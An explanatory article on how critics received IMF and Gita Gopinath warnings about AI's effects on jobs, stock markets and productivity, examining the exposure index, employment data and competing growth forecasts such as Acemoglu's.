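# Reception and criticism of Gita Gopinath's and the IMF's warnings about AI and the economy

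## What Gopinath and the IMF have said about AI

Gita Gopinath is an economist at Harvard University and a former second-in-command of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Since 2023 she has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could put a large number of people out of work, especially in a recession, and she has urged governments to prepare. IMF economists have also published estimates of how AI will affect work and growth. The best known is that almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide are "exposed" to AI. Critics have disputed that estimate, the IMF's expectations for output, and the recession warning and the policy advice that came with it. Most of them dispute the IMF's figures, or this way of measuring jobs' exposure to AI in general, and do not mention Gopinath.

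Gopinath joined the IMF as chief economist in January 2019 and became first deputy managing director in January 2022 (IMF, 2025). She left to return to Harvard at the end of August 2025. According to Harvard University's *Gita Gopinath* page, she also directs its new Global Economics Lab, whose subjects include AI. Her research is on international finance and macroeconomics, and Harvard University's *Bio and CV* page lists exchange rates, trade, debt and financial crises as her topics. Her warnings reflect this background and are mostly about what AI could do in a crisis.

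The IMF has 191 member countries. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, described it as a "guardian of international economic and financial stability" (Georgieva (2026), in *Shaping Asia’s Future*). Its staff monitor members' economies, publish forecasts in the regular World Economic Outlook report, and run lending programmes for governments in trouble, such as those of Argentina and Ukraine. The press reports its warnings about AI so widely largely because finance ministries already deal with the Fund and business reporters already follow its forecasts and meetings.

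Headlines that begin "IMF warns" can refer to Georgieva, who heads the organisation, to Gopinath, who was her deputy until August 2025 and has since spoken as a professor, or to the staff economists who wrote the studies. Neither Georgieva nor Gopinath wrote the study behind the 40 percent figure. The two women and the staff economists have made different claims, with different degrees of caution.

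### Warnings about jobs

In June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Gopinath told the Financial Times that governments and other institutions had to "move quickly on all fronts" to regulate AI and prepare for "probably substantial disruptions in labor markets". *The IMF's No. 2 official says experts were wrong* (Prakash, 2023) reported the interview and a speech she gave in Glasgow the same week, in which she said AI could be as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution. She called the uncertainty "tremendous" but did not think it was a reason to wait.

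Gopinath based her argument on the history of factory automation. Economists had long reasoned that machines raise productivity, or output per hour of work, and that workers who lost their jobs to machines would find new ones in other industries. The prediction about productivity proved more accurate than the one about jobs. Gopinath called the belief that laid-off workers would find their own way "a very bad assumption to make", and said countries should have made sure they got productive work.

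In January 2024, *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) estimated that almost 40 percent of employment worldwide is exposed to AI. The share was about 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries.

Economists who study technology usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, only some of which a machine may be able to do. An occupation is "exposed" to the degree that AI could technically perform or assist with its tasks. Exposure does not show whether there will be displacement, which is the actual loss of a job or of work because a machine now does it.

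Cazzaniga and colleagues illustrated the difference with judges and clerical workers. Both are highly exposed, judges because AI has become good at analysing text. But society is unlikely to let an unsupervised machine hand down rulings, so the economists expected AI to make judges more productive rather than replace them. Clerical workers have less of this protection and run a greater risk of displacement. The economists call this protection complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to help workers in an occupation rather than replace them, given the job's responsibilities, setting and required skills. In the average advanced economy, the 60 percent of employment in highly exposed jobs consisted of 27 percent with high complementarity, where AI may well help workers, and 33 percent with low complementarity, where it may displace them.

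The study is a staff discussion note, a type of paper that the IMF publishes to invite comments and debate. Cazzaniga and colleagues' disclaimer on the title page attributes the views to the authors, not to the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. Strictly, journalists are therefore wrong to introduce the 40 percent with "the IMF estimates", but the IMF's own leadership did not keep to the distinction either. Georgieva presented the findings in a blog post, republished by the news agency Inter Press Service (IPS's *AI Will Transform the Global Economy* (2024)), in which she called the work both an analysis by IMF staff and "the IMF analysis".

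Georgieva wrote in the post that the net effect of AI was "difficult to foresee". She wrote that roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies may benefit from AI. In the other half, AI may take over key tasks, which could lower wages and reduce hiring, and "in the most extreme cases" some of the jobs may disappear. She also expected AI to worsen inequality in most scenarios, partly because the profits from higher productivity go to people who own capital.

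Four months later, she was less careful at an event in Zurich. She said AI was hitting the labour market "like a tsunami", and Reuters' *IMF chief* (2024) reported her as adding that it would probably affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent worldwide within two years. The percentages match the staff note, but the deadline is hard to reconcile with Cazzaniga and colleagues' statement in it that the pace of adoption was difficult to foresee. The two years ended in May 2026, but it is impossible to settle whether she was right, since almost any change to a job could count as an effect.

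Gopinath made her fullest statement on 30 May 2024, in a speech at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva that the IMF published as *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024). She warned that AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a deep and long crisis, a danger she thought others had neglected. She argued that firms that keep replaceable workers in good years tend to let them go in bad ones, and that AI could cause further trouble in financial markets and supply chains at the same time. She recommended changes to taxes, to support for workers and to financial supervision.

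She also said that an estimated 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies were at risk of replacement by AI, compared with 20 percent in emerging markets and 18 percent in low-income countries. She did not say where these estimates came from, but they are close to the shares of jobs that the staff economists had found to have high exposure and low complementarity, which were 33, 24 and 18 percent. The staff economists also described those jobs as at risk of displacement, so Gopinath did not exaggerate their finding. Neither she nor they estimated how many of these jobs would be lost.

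Near the end of the speech she said, "I am outlining a significant risk, not making a prediction." The distinction is easy to miss because she also said the world economy was certain to see another downturn. She left open whether AI would make that downturn worse, and she thought governments could do a good deal to prevent that.

Press reports kept some of this. Fortune (2024) fairly reported that a downturn could become a full-blown crisis unless someone dealt with the risks of AI. In November 2024 Gopinath returned to the theme at the magazine's conference in New York, and Fortune (2024) paraphrased her as saying that the widespread replacement of workers by AI "won’t happen until a recession strikes". That is a stronger claim than the one in Geneva, because it assumes the replacement will happen and leaves only the timing open.

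In March 2026, by then a Harvard professor, Gopinath compared AI with the automation that followed the 2008 financial crisis, on a panel with the economists Carmen Reinhart and Dani Rodrik. Many firms automated after that crisis instead of rehiring, and the result was a severe jobless recovery, a period in which output grows again but employment does not. The Harvard Gazette's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI* quotes her as saying that the present threat to jobs is "of a much bigger magnitude". Her warning was conditional, as in the Geneva speech. She saw a risk of very large job losses "if we end up having a recession in a few years".

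On the same panel, Gopinath discussed how AI could affect public finances by lowering the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Most governments raise the bulk of their revenue by taxing earnings from work. If AI shifts a lot of income from workers to owners, she said, governments will not be able to pay for their present entitlement programmes without a higher tax on income from capital.

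Georgieva made a similar point in October 2026, at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. She warned that AI could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour, and she again used the tsunami image from Zurich. "It is a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless", she said on 12 October, as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026).

Her other remarks that week suggest that the phrase was not a forecast of mass unemployment. She said the people to worry about first were young people entering the labour market, because the routine jobs in which they would normally start are disappearing. But she also asked her audience to "burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people", saying that AI was shifting that demand for now, though this might change (Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*).

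On 16 October she said that AI might transform or create about 10 percent of jobs, that repetitive work would disappear, and that people who gain from the investment boom would spend money that creates service jobs. "The net impact is positive", she concluded, though she conceded that "services don’t pay a lot" (Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). The same day she said that the risks of AI may exceed its opportunities without adequate safeguards (AsiaOne (2026), in *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards*).

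In late 2026, Georgieva's position was that AI adds jobs on balance but replaces good first jobs with worse ones. Gopinath fears a sudden and very large loss of jobs, which she ties to a recession that has not yet come. Evidence that employment is holding up therefore does little to refute either of them, because it fits Georgieva's account of the present and does not test Gopinath's scenario.

### The warning about AI share prices

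Gopinath's other warning about AI concerns the stock market. She made it in an article for *The Economist* in October 2025, a few weeks after leaving the IMF, and the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025) reprinted the article. Enthusiasm about AI had driven American share prices close to a record, and she asked what would happen if they fell as far as they did in the dotcom crash that began in 2000.

By her calculation, American households would lose over $20 trillion, about 70 percent of a year's US output. People spend less when they feel poorer, and she estimated that the loss could cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and overall economic growth by two, before counting any fall in investment. Foreign investors could lose more than $15 trillion, about a fifth of the annual output of the rest of the world. In the dotcom crash they lost around $2 trillion, or $4 trillion in today's money.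 The losses would be so much larger now because both American households and foreigners hold far more American shares. She added that two of the usual cushions might fail, because the dollar, which tends to rise in a crisis, might not do so this time, and governments with record debts would have less room to spend.

The $20 trillion household figure depends a good deal on how one measures the dotcom crash. Econbrowser's *What If?*, a blog post that took up Gopinath's scenario, starts with about $51 trillion of household wealth in shares and mutual funds in mid-2025 and applies a 26 percent fall, which would be a loss of about $13 trillion. A $20 trillion loss from the same base would require a fall of almost 40 percent. The two calculations probably cover different stretches of the decline that began in 2000. Either loss would be enormous, but the $20 trillion figure is better read as a rough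 estimate.

This warning also drew one of the few published attacks that name Gopinath. In *The Sky Isn't Falling*, an opinion piece on an Indian website, Doshi (2025) accused her of relying on "speculative fears" and "selective data" and of treating American economic dominance unfairly. The charge of speculation is partly fair because she gave no probability for the crash, but she was estimating the effects of a crash of a given size, which does not require a probability.

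She returned to the subject in a speech at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference in May 2026. By then she estimated that a crash on the dotcom scale would reduce US output by 2.5 percentage points, enough to cause a recession through the loss of wealth alone. She said foreigners held about $41 trillion of American shares, equal to 44 percent of output outside the United States, up from about 20 percent before the 2008 financial crisis. She also stressed how much AI was supporting growth through share prices, trade, and spending on data centres and chips. South Korea, for example, was booming because of its chip exports, despite the war in Iran (Gopinath (2026), in *The Third Wave*).

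In November 2026, Gopinath went from describing a scenario to making a forecast. "I personally think that there will be a correction", she said on an Indian podcast, though she called its timing "impossible to tell". Companies were investing close to $1 trillion in AI that year, and she found it hard to see how all of them could earn it back in such fierce competition. She said a large correction could take US growth to zero or below (IANS's *Gita Gopinath warns of correction in AI boom* (2026)).

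So the caveat from Geneva does not apply to everything she has said about AI. She has predicted a fall in share prices, but has described large job losses as a risk. The two warnings are compatible, even though one supposes that AI is good enough to replace workers and the other that it will disappoint investors, because competition can wipe out AI companies' profits even when their products work well. A crash could then cause a recession, during which, she argues, other firms would start to replace their workers.

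## Whether "40 percent of jobs exposed" tells us about job losses

In fearing mass replacement in a recession, Gopinath assumes that AI can do the work of a very large number of people. Her figures for this probably come from the January 2024 staff note, but the note's method ranks occupations against one another, so it cannot show how many jobs AI can do, let alone how many will disappear.

### How the economists built the figure

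Cazzaniga and colleagues started from an existing score, the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. The index links ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an IMF working paper, explain how it works. Each ability gets a crowdsourced score for how closely it relates to each application. Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. The ten scores add up to the ability's exposure to AI. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, with more weight on those that are common and important in the job:

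AIOE of an occupation = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

The sums run over the 52 abilities. A is an ability's exposure to AI, L is how common the ability is in the occupation, and I is how important it is there. The data on abilities come from O*NET, a US database of nearly 1,000 occupations.

The AIOE does not separate jobs AI would help with from jobs it would take over, so Pizzinelli and colleagues added a score for complementarity. They chose 11 working conditions from O*NET, including face-to-face discussion, responsibility for other people's health and the consequences of an error, and added the amount of training a job requires. They sorted these into six groups and averaged them. The scores run from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. They acknowledge that they used their own judgement to choose the conditions, but they found that no single group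 had an excessive influence on the result.

Cazzaniga and colleagues then classed each of the two scores as "high" if it was above the median, the middle of the ranking. They counted how many people work in occupations above and below the two medians, which gave them the 40 percent for the world and the separate shares for richer and poorer countries.

Because the cutoff for "high" exposure is the median, about half of all occupations fall above it, whatever AI can do. If AI became twice as good at everything, the ranking and the 40 percent would stay the same. The figure means that about 40 percent of the world's workers are in the more exposed half of occupations. The share is larger in rich countries because more people there have professional, managerial and clerical jobs.

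A stricter cutoff would have produced a much smaller number. With the cutoff at the median, almost 70 percent of workers in the UK, 60 percent in the US and 41 percent in Brazil are in highly exposed jobs. Pizzinelli and colleagues also reported the share of workers in the top fifth of occupations by exposure, which was 40 percent in the UK, almost 30 percent in the US, and under 15 percent in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. Neither cutoff is more correct, because the index doesn't identify the point at which a job becomes replaceable.

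The best defence of the method is that it was meant for comparisons. Britain is more exposed than Brazil, and Brazil more than India, wherever one sets the threshold for counting a job as exposed. Pizzinelli and colleagues made this argument themselves, and concluded that the AIOE is "not apt to provide a headline figure of how many workers are exposed" and that it would not be prudent to attempt one yet.

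That was in October 2023. Three months later, the same five people and three others published the staff note, which gave such a figure in its summary. Several pages in, the note repeats that the scores only show whether one occupation is more exposed than another. Few criticisms of the 40 percent figure are more damaging than this one from people who helped produce it.

Cazzaniga and colleagues listed further limits. They held the size of each sector fixed and assumed that the tasks in each occupation would not change, so they considered the results more relevant to the short and medium term. They also assumed that AI affects everyone in an occupation the same way, and that people in the same occupation do much the same tasks all over the world, although the underlying data describe American jobs. On this last point, Pizzinelli and colleagues argue that the essential activities of a job vary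 little between countries, and that statisticians usually give different job titles to workers who use very different equipment. This is plausible for a machine operator, but less so for a shopkeeper or a clerk in a poor country, where one person may do the work of several American occupations.

The worldwide figure is also based on only 72 broad groups of occupations, compared with more than 400 for countries with better data. Such choices can change how a job is classified. Pizzinelli and colleagues placed surgeons below the threshold for exposure, while the staff note gives them as an example of a highly exposed job that AI will probably help.

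### How a category became a claim

Descriptions of the 33 percent of jobs in advanced economies with high exposure and low complementarity changed within a few months. Cazzaniga and colleagues first defined the group as occupations in which AI is more likely to replace human tasks, which is not the same as replacing the worker. Later in the note they called them "occupations at risk of displacement". In slides from March 2024, Florence Jaumotte, who co-wrote the note, put "at risk" in quotation marks. In late May, Gopinath said in Geneva, according to the speech on the IMF website, that an estimated 30 percent of jobs were "at risk of being replaced by AI".

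Her listeners had no way of knowing that the risk was relative. "Low complementarity" means that an occupation has less protection than the median occupation. A job in the less protected half can still be safe, and one in the better protected half can be in danger. Pizzinelli and colleagues warned that the protection depends on what people are willing to leave to a machine, and could weaken as AI improves and gains their trust.

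Georgieva's wording has also varied. In February 2026 she told an Indian interviewer that AI would affect 40 percent of jobs worldwide and 60 percent in advanced economies in the next few years, by enhancing them, making them more productive or replacing them (Business Today, 2026). In October she returned to "exposed" in an IMF blog post, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026). That wording matches the study, which measures what AI could technically do. Her February statement turned that measure into a forecast for the next few years.

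The staff note's economic model does not estimate job losses. Workers in the model always supply the same amount of labour, so displacement shows up as lower earnings, not unemployment. Cazzaniga and colleagues also assumed in every scenario that capital's share of income would rise by 5.5 percentage points and labour's share would fall by the same amount. They took this figure from the change between 1980 and 2014, and AI may not repeat that pattern.

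### Costs, demand and competing measures

Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would not show whether employers gain from using it. A firm will not automate a task if the system costs more than the wages it saves. In January 2024, the month of the IMF's note, Maja Svanberg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues estimated that 36 percent of US jobs outside farming had at least one task exposed to computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images, but only 8 percent had one worth automating. Their study, *Beyond AI Exposure*, was about exposure estimates in general, not about Gopinath.

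These costs fall over time. Much of the expense in that study came from building a system for each task, and general-purpose models can now interpret images without special training, so the 8 percent is probably too low today. But the objection still applies to the IMF's figure because, as Cazzaniga and colleagues conceded, their framework leaves out the speed of adoption and its costs to firms.

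They also left out the effect of AI on demand, which can turn job losses into gains. Suppose 100 translators produce 1,000 pages a day, and AI cuts the labour needed for each page by 20 percent. If customers still want only 1,000 pages, 80 translators can do the work. But suppose the price also falls by 20 percent, because labour is the main cost and competition forces firms to pass on the saving. Customers will then buy more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent.

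If the elasticity is constant at ε, employment becomes 0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) times its original level. The first factor is the labour needed per page and the second is the number of pages, both relative to their original levels.

| Price elasticity (ε) | Pages sold per day | Translators needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,118 | 89 | −11% |
| 1 | 1,250 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,563 | 125 | +25% |

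The technology and the exposure score are the same in all three rows, so we cannot predict from exposure alone even whether employment in an occupation will rise or fall.

This is a strong objection to treating exposed jobs as lost jobs, but it does not show that those jobs are safe. If firms keep half of the saving and cut the price by only 10 percent, employment falls by about 1 percent even with an elasticity of 2. Demand also has limits, since a company needs only so many payrolls processed, however low the price. And if AI could do nearly all of the work, demand would have to grow enormously to keep the same number of people employed.

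Demand can also grow in other parts of the economy, as Georgieva argued when she predicted new service jobs. In the February interview, she said that one in ten US jobs already requires AI-related skills and pays more, which leaves people with more to spend in restaurants and hotels (Business Today). In October, she gave the example of young people who would once have gone into routine professional jobs but were now serving coffee at Starbucks, as Kurtenbach reported. The number of jobs would not fall in that case, even though these workers had lost the chance of a professional job.

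Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. Felten and his colleagues base their measure, the AIOE, on a comparison of AI applications with human abilities. Michael Webb compares the text of AI patents with descriptions of tasks. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues consider whether a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a task takes. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that the AIOE broadly agrees with Webb's measure, but that jobs ranked high on the AIOE tend to rank low on a measure by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs. Pizzinelli and colleagues had to reconstruct the Goldman Sachs measure from its published description, which may explain part of the disagreement.

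The disagreement among measures matters less for young American workers than one might expect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tried five alternatives to their main measure, including the AIOE. With each, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while it grew in the least exposed occupations. The measures therefore seem to rank jobs in a way that reflects real differences, though none of them identifies the level of exposure at which jobs become at risk.

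### What has happened to employment since 2022

Their study is also the most detailed test so far of whether exposure goes together with job losses. The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They were not responding to the IMF, and their main exposure measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues.

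They found no widespread displacement among workers as a whole. Employment in their sample grew about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They cite several other studies with similar results, including a 2025 study by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues, published by the Budget Lab at Yale.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The cause is mostly that firms are hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, so the usual image of a worker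 losing a job to a machine does not fit very well.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists. The decline for young workers is concentrated in the first group. This partly supports the IMF economists' decision to add a complementarity score, although the two teams measured complementarity in very different ways.

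But it contradicts the staff note's assumption that AI affects everyone in an occupation equally. The note also expected older workers to have more trouble adapting and suggested that younger ones might be better placed to benefit. So far, in the US, the young have done worse. Jaumotte came closer to predicting this in her slides of March 2024, warning that young people might miss the "stepping-stone jobs" through which they enter the labour market.

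Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, and the most serious of the weaknesses they discuss concerns education. In one set of estimates, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When the economists adjusted for the share of people in each occupation with a degree, the difference shrank to 9 points and was only weakly significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Degrees may also indicate the kind of textbook knowledge that AI replaces most easily, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

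Timing is another problem, because exposed occupations were already declining relative to the least exposed ones before ChatGPT. They had gained about 13 points on that group during the pandemic boom, by mid-2020, and have lost about 30 since. The economists estimate that about 13 of those 30 points only reversed the boom. A return to normal would not explain the other 17, which took the exposed occupations below where they stood in 2018 and 2019.

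The gap between the most and least exposed young workers is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole US economy, let alone the world.

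Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have proposed interest rates as an alternative explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Their estimate stayed almost the same when they accounted for this sensitivity, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. This is a good reply, but it is incomplete because their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. They acknowledge that it may therefore miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

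Georgieva's statements about the same period seem to conflict. In February 2026 she said the evidence already showed a "very significant" impact on the labour market. On 15 October, three days after The Irish Times quoted her on the "slow-moving tsunami", she wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far (Georgieva). The same post cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific that found employers' demand has "declined about 10 percent in highly AI-exposed occupations", while demand for people who can use AI is growing.

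Her October statement is defensible if it refers to total employment, where American payroll data show no widespread loss, but it is too sweeping for entry-level jobs.

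## How much AI will raise output: the IMF, Acemoglu and more bullish forecasts

The IMF's economists expect AI to make the world richer even if some people lose their jobs to it. Economists' forecasts of the extra output over the next decade range from about 1 percent to 16 percent or more.

The forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Gross domestic product (GDP) is total output. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it grows when output rises by more than added workers and machines can explain. Labour productivity, or output per hour, rises both when TFP rises and when workers get more equipment. A forecast for GDP growth is therefore usually higher than one for TFP growth, even if the forecasters agree about AI.

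### Where the IMF's numbers come from

The January 2024 staff note contains a simulation of the British economy as well as the exposure figures. Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential and ran three scenarios, each starting from the same 5.5-point fall in labour's share of income.

In the first scenario, AI helps workers in high-complementarity jobs only mildly. Output rises by almost 10 percent, mostly because firms invest more, while TFP rises only a little. In the second, AI helps them a lot. Output rises by about as much, but the total income of low earners falls by 2 percent while that of top earners rises by almost 8 percent. The third scenario adds a general boost to productivity. Output then rises by 16 percent and TFP by almost 4 percent, mainly in the first ten years, and everyone's income rises.

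The 16 percent figure follows almost directly from an assumption. The economists chose the size of the boost so that workers' productivity would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years, which compounds to 16 percent. They took the 1.5 points from the low end of a range that Goldman Sachs economists had drawn from studies of individual firms.

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues extended the analysis to the whole world in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper from April 2025. They scaled the TFP gain in each region by the region's exposure to AI and its "preparedness", an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. After ten years, world GDP is 1.3 percent higher in their low scenario and nearly 4 percent higher in their high one. Output rises by 1.8 to 5.4 percent in the United States, 1.2 to 3.5 percent in China and 0.9 to 2.7 percent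 in low-income countries.

Here too the productivity gain is an input. Cerutti and colleagues based it on UK simulations from the staff note and a related study, so their paper is not independent evidence for the size of the gain. The paper adds a comparison between countries, which depends on the exposure scores. They again counted the workers above the median, which makes Britain about 1.7 times as exposed as Brazil. If they had counted only the top fifth of occupations, the ratio would be above 2.6, and Brazil's share of the gains would look smaller.

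Georgieva gave a higher figure in October 2026, when she wrote that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year for ten years. That compounds to about 5.1 percent, more than the high scenario of the 2025 paper. Cerutti and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology added 0.47 points a year to US TFP growth between 1995 and 2006. Georgieva is suggesting that AI could raise global growth by about as much as computers and the internet raised US growth in their best decade.

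### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He was disputing forecasts by Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey, not those of the IMF or Gopinath.

He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

TFP gain = share of GDP from the tasks AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

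If bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of GDP and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources. Even very good software can't produce a large gain if the task is a small part of the economy.

Acemoglu needed four numbers to apply the formula:

- **Exposed tasks: 20 percent.** Eloundou and colleagues had used GPT-4 to rate about 19,000 work tasks. He kept those where AI would affect more than half of the activities, and weighted them by wages.
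- **Profitable to automate: 23 percent of those.** This comes from the MIT study of computer vision. He applied it to all AI because he had no other source, and acknowledged that this was "not an innocuous step".
- **Labour cost saving: 27 percent.** This is the average of two studies. In one, people finished writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT. In the other, customer-service workers became about 14 percent faster with an AI assistant.
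- **Labour's share of costs: 0.535.** The savings apply only to labour, so he scaled them down to 14.4 percent of total cost.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 4.6 percent of GDP, and multiplying all four gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu left out an experiment in which programmers worked 55.8 percent faster, because the task suited the software unusually well. Including it would raise the total to 0.89 percent.

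He then argued that even 0.66 percent is too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success and simple rules for achieving it, such as transcribing or keeping records. Diagnosing a patient or advising a client depends much more on context, and the right answer is often unclear. He classed about 73 percent of the exposed tasks as easy and assumed a labour saving of only 7 percent on the rest, half of what the customer-service study had found, which lowers the TFP gain to 0.53 percent. The 7 percent is a guess, as he more or less says, since hardly anyone had automated such tasks yet.

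His GDP estimates are higher because firms invest more when productivity rises. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, GDP rises by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade. If investment responds more strongly, as it did to earlier automation, GDP rises by 1.4 to 1.56 percent.

### What the critics changed

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, replied to Acemoglu's April 2024 draft, in which the estimated TFP gain was still 0.71 percent. He objected to the method more than to the number (Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024)). He argued that adding up savings on existing tasks leaves out the value of new products and the gain when better firms drive out the least productive ones. Cowen thought a rise of 0.71 percentage points a year was plausible, ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

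Maxwell Tabarrok made a similar complaint in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, pointing out that Acemoglu lists four ways AI can raise productivity but counts only two. Acemoglu leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do. Tabarrok argued that electricity and cheap steel raised output mostly in this way, and that the technology behind chatbots already helps to train robots and detect credit-card fraud. Acemoglu also leaves out new tasks for workers, which he says could matter more than savings on old ones.

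Acemoglu had already addressed the point about new tasks. He expected the industry to concentrate on automation and online advertising, and thought that some new uses, such as manipulative social media, would raise GDP while making people worse off. That justifies caution in using GDP to measure welfare, but it is a poor reason to leave out useful new products altogether. He offers no evidence that the harmful products will outweigh the useful ones.

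He also set aside AI's effect on science, because large advances did not seem likely within ten years. Of his exclusions, this one has held up worst, given how far AI has come in research since 2024. But discoveries take time to reach the economy. Aghion and Bunel (2024) note in *AI and Growth* that even if AI identifies millions of possible new materials, someone still has to test them. Charles Jones argues more broadly that "weak links", the steps AI can't speed up, hold back the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes his work alongside a rival model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

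Aghion and Bunel also kept the formula and changed the inputs. They objected mainly to the 23 percent figure, which reflects what was profitable at the costs of the time and so assumes that AI will not get cheaper for a decade. They calculated that if computing costs continue to fall by 22 percent a year, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. They also used higher numbers for exposure and labour savings, and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24.

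Their change to the exposure figure is a mistake. The 60 percent they use is Pizzinelli and colleagues' share of workers with above-median exposure, but the formula needs the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI can do. The last column below restores the 20 percent and keeps their other inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | The same, with 20% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% |
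| Profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 2.3% |

So about two-thirds of their estimate comes from a misreading of the exposure figure. The remainder is still more than three times the original 0.66 percent, and the argument about falling costs is sound.

Another problem, as Tabarrok observed, is that the exposure scores and the experiments date from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reruns the formula with gains measured on later models and projected improvements, and reaches about 20 percent over ten years. That result is probably much too high. The paper seems to multiply a 175 percent rise in productivity by the exposed share and the labour share, as if the rise were a cost saving and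 every exposed task were worth automating. But a worker who produces 175 percent more per hour can do the same work in about 36 percent of the time, a saving of 64 percent. With that saving and half of the exposed tasks automated, the formula gives about 3.4 percent.

As of late 2026, I think the formula implies a gain in total factor productivity of a few percent over a decade, not counting new products or faster research.

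### The forecasts on one scale

Several other forecasts fall between the extremes. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, according to their abstract, which the Japanese blogger himaginary quotes in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London puts the gain in labour productivity at up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to a talk announcement by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. The World Trade Organization projects that AI will raise world GDP by 12 to 13 percent by 2040 (Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*). Acemoglu set out to dispute the Goldman Sachs and McKinsey figures below.

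| Forecast | What it measures | Extra growth per year (points) | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP, US | 0.07 | 0.66% |
| Acemoglu | GDP, US | 0.09–0.15 | 0.93–1.56% |
| Cerutti and colleagues | GDP, world | 0.13–0.4 | 1.3% to nearly 4% |
| Georgieva | GDP, world | 0.5 | 5.1% |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | TFP, advanced economies | 0.68 | 7% |
| Goldman Sachs | GDP, world | 0.7 | 7% |
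| World Trade Organization | GDP, world | 0.8 | 8% |
| Haskel | Labour productivity, US | up to 1 | up to 10% |
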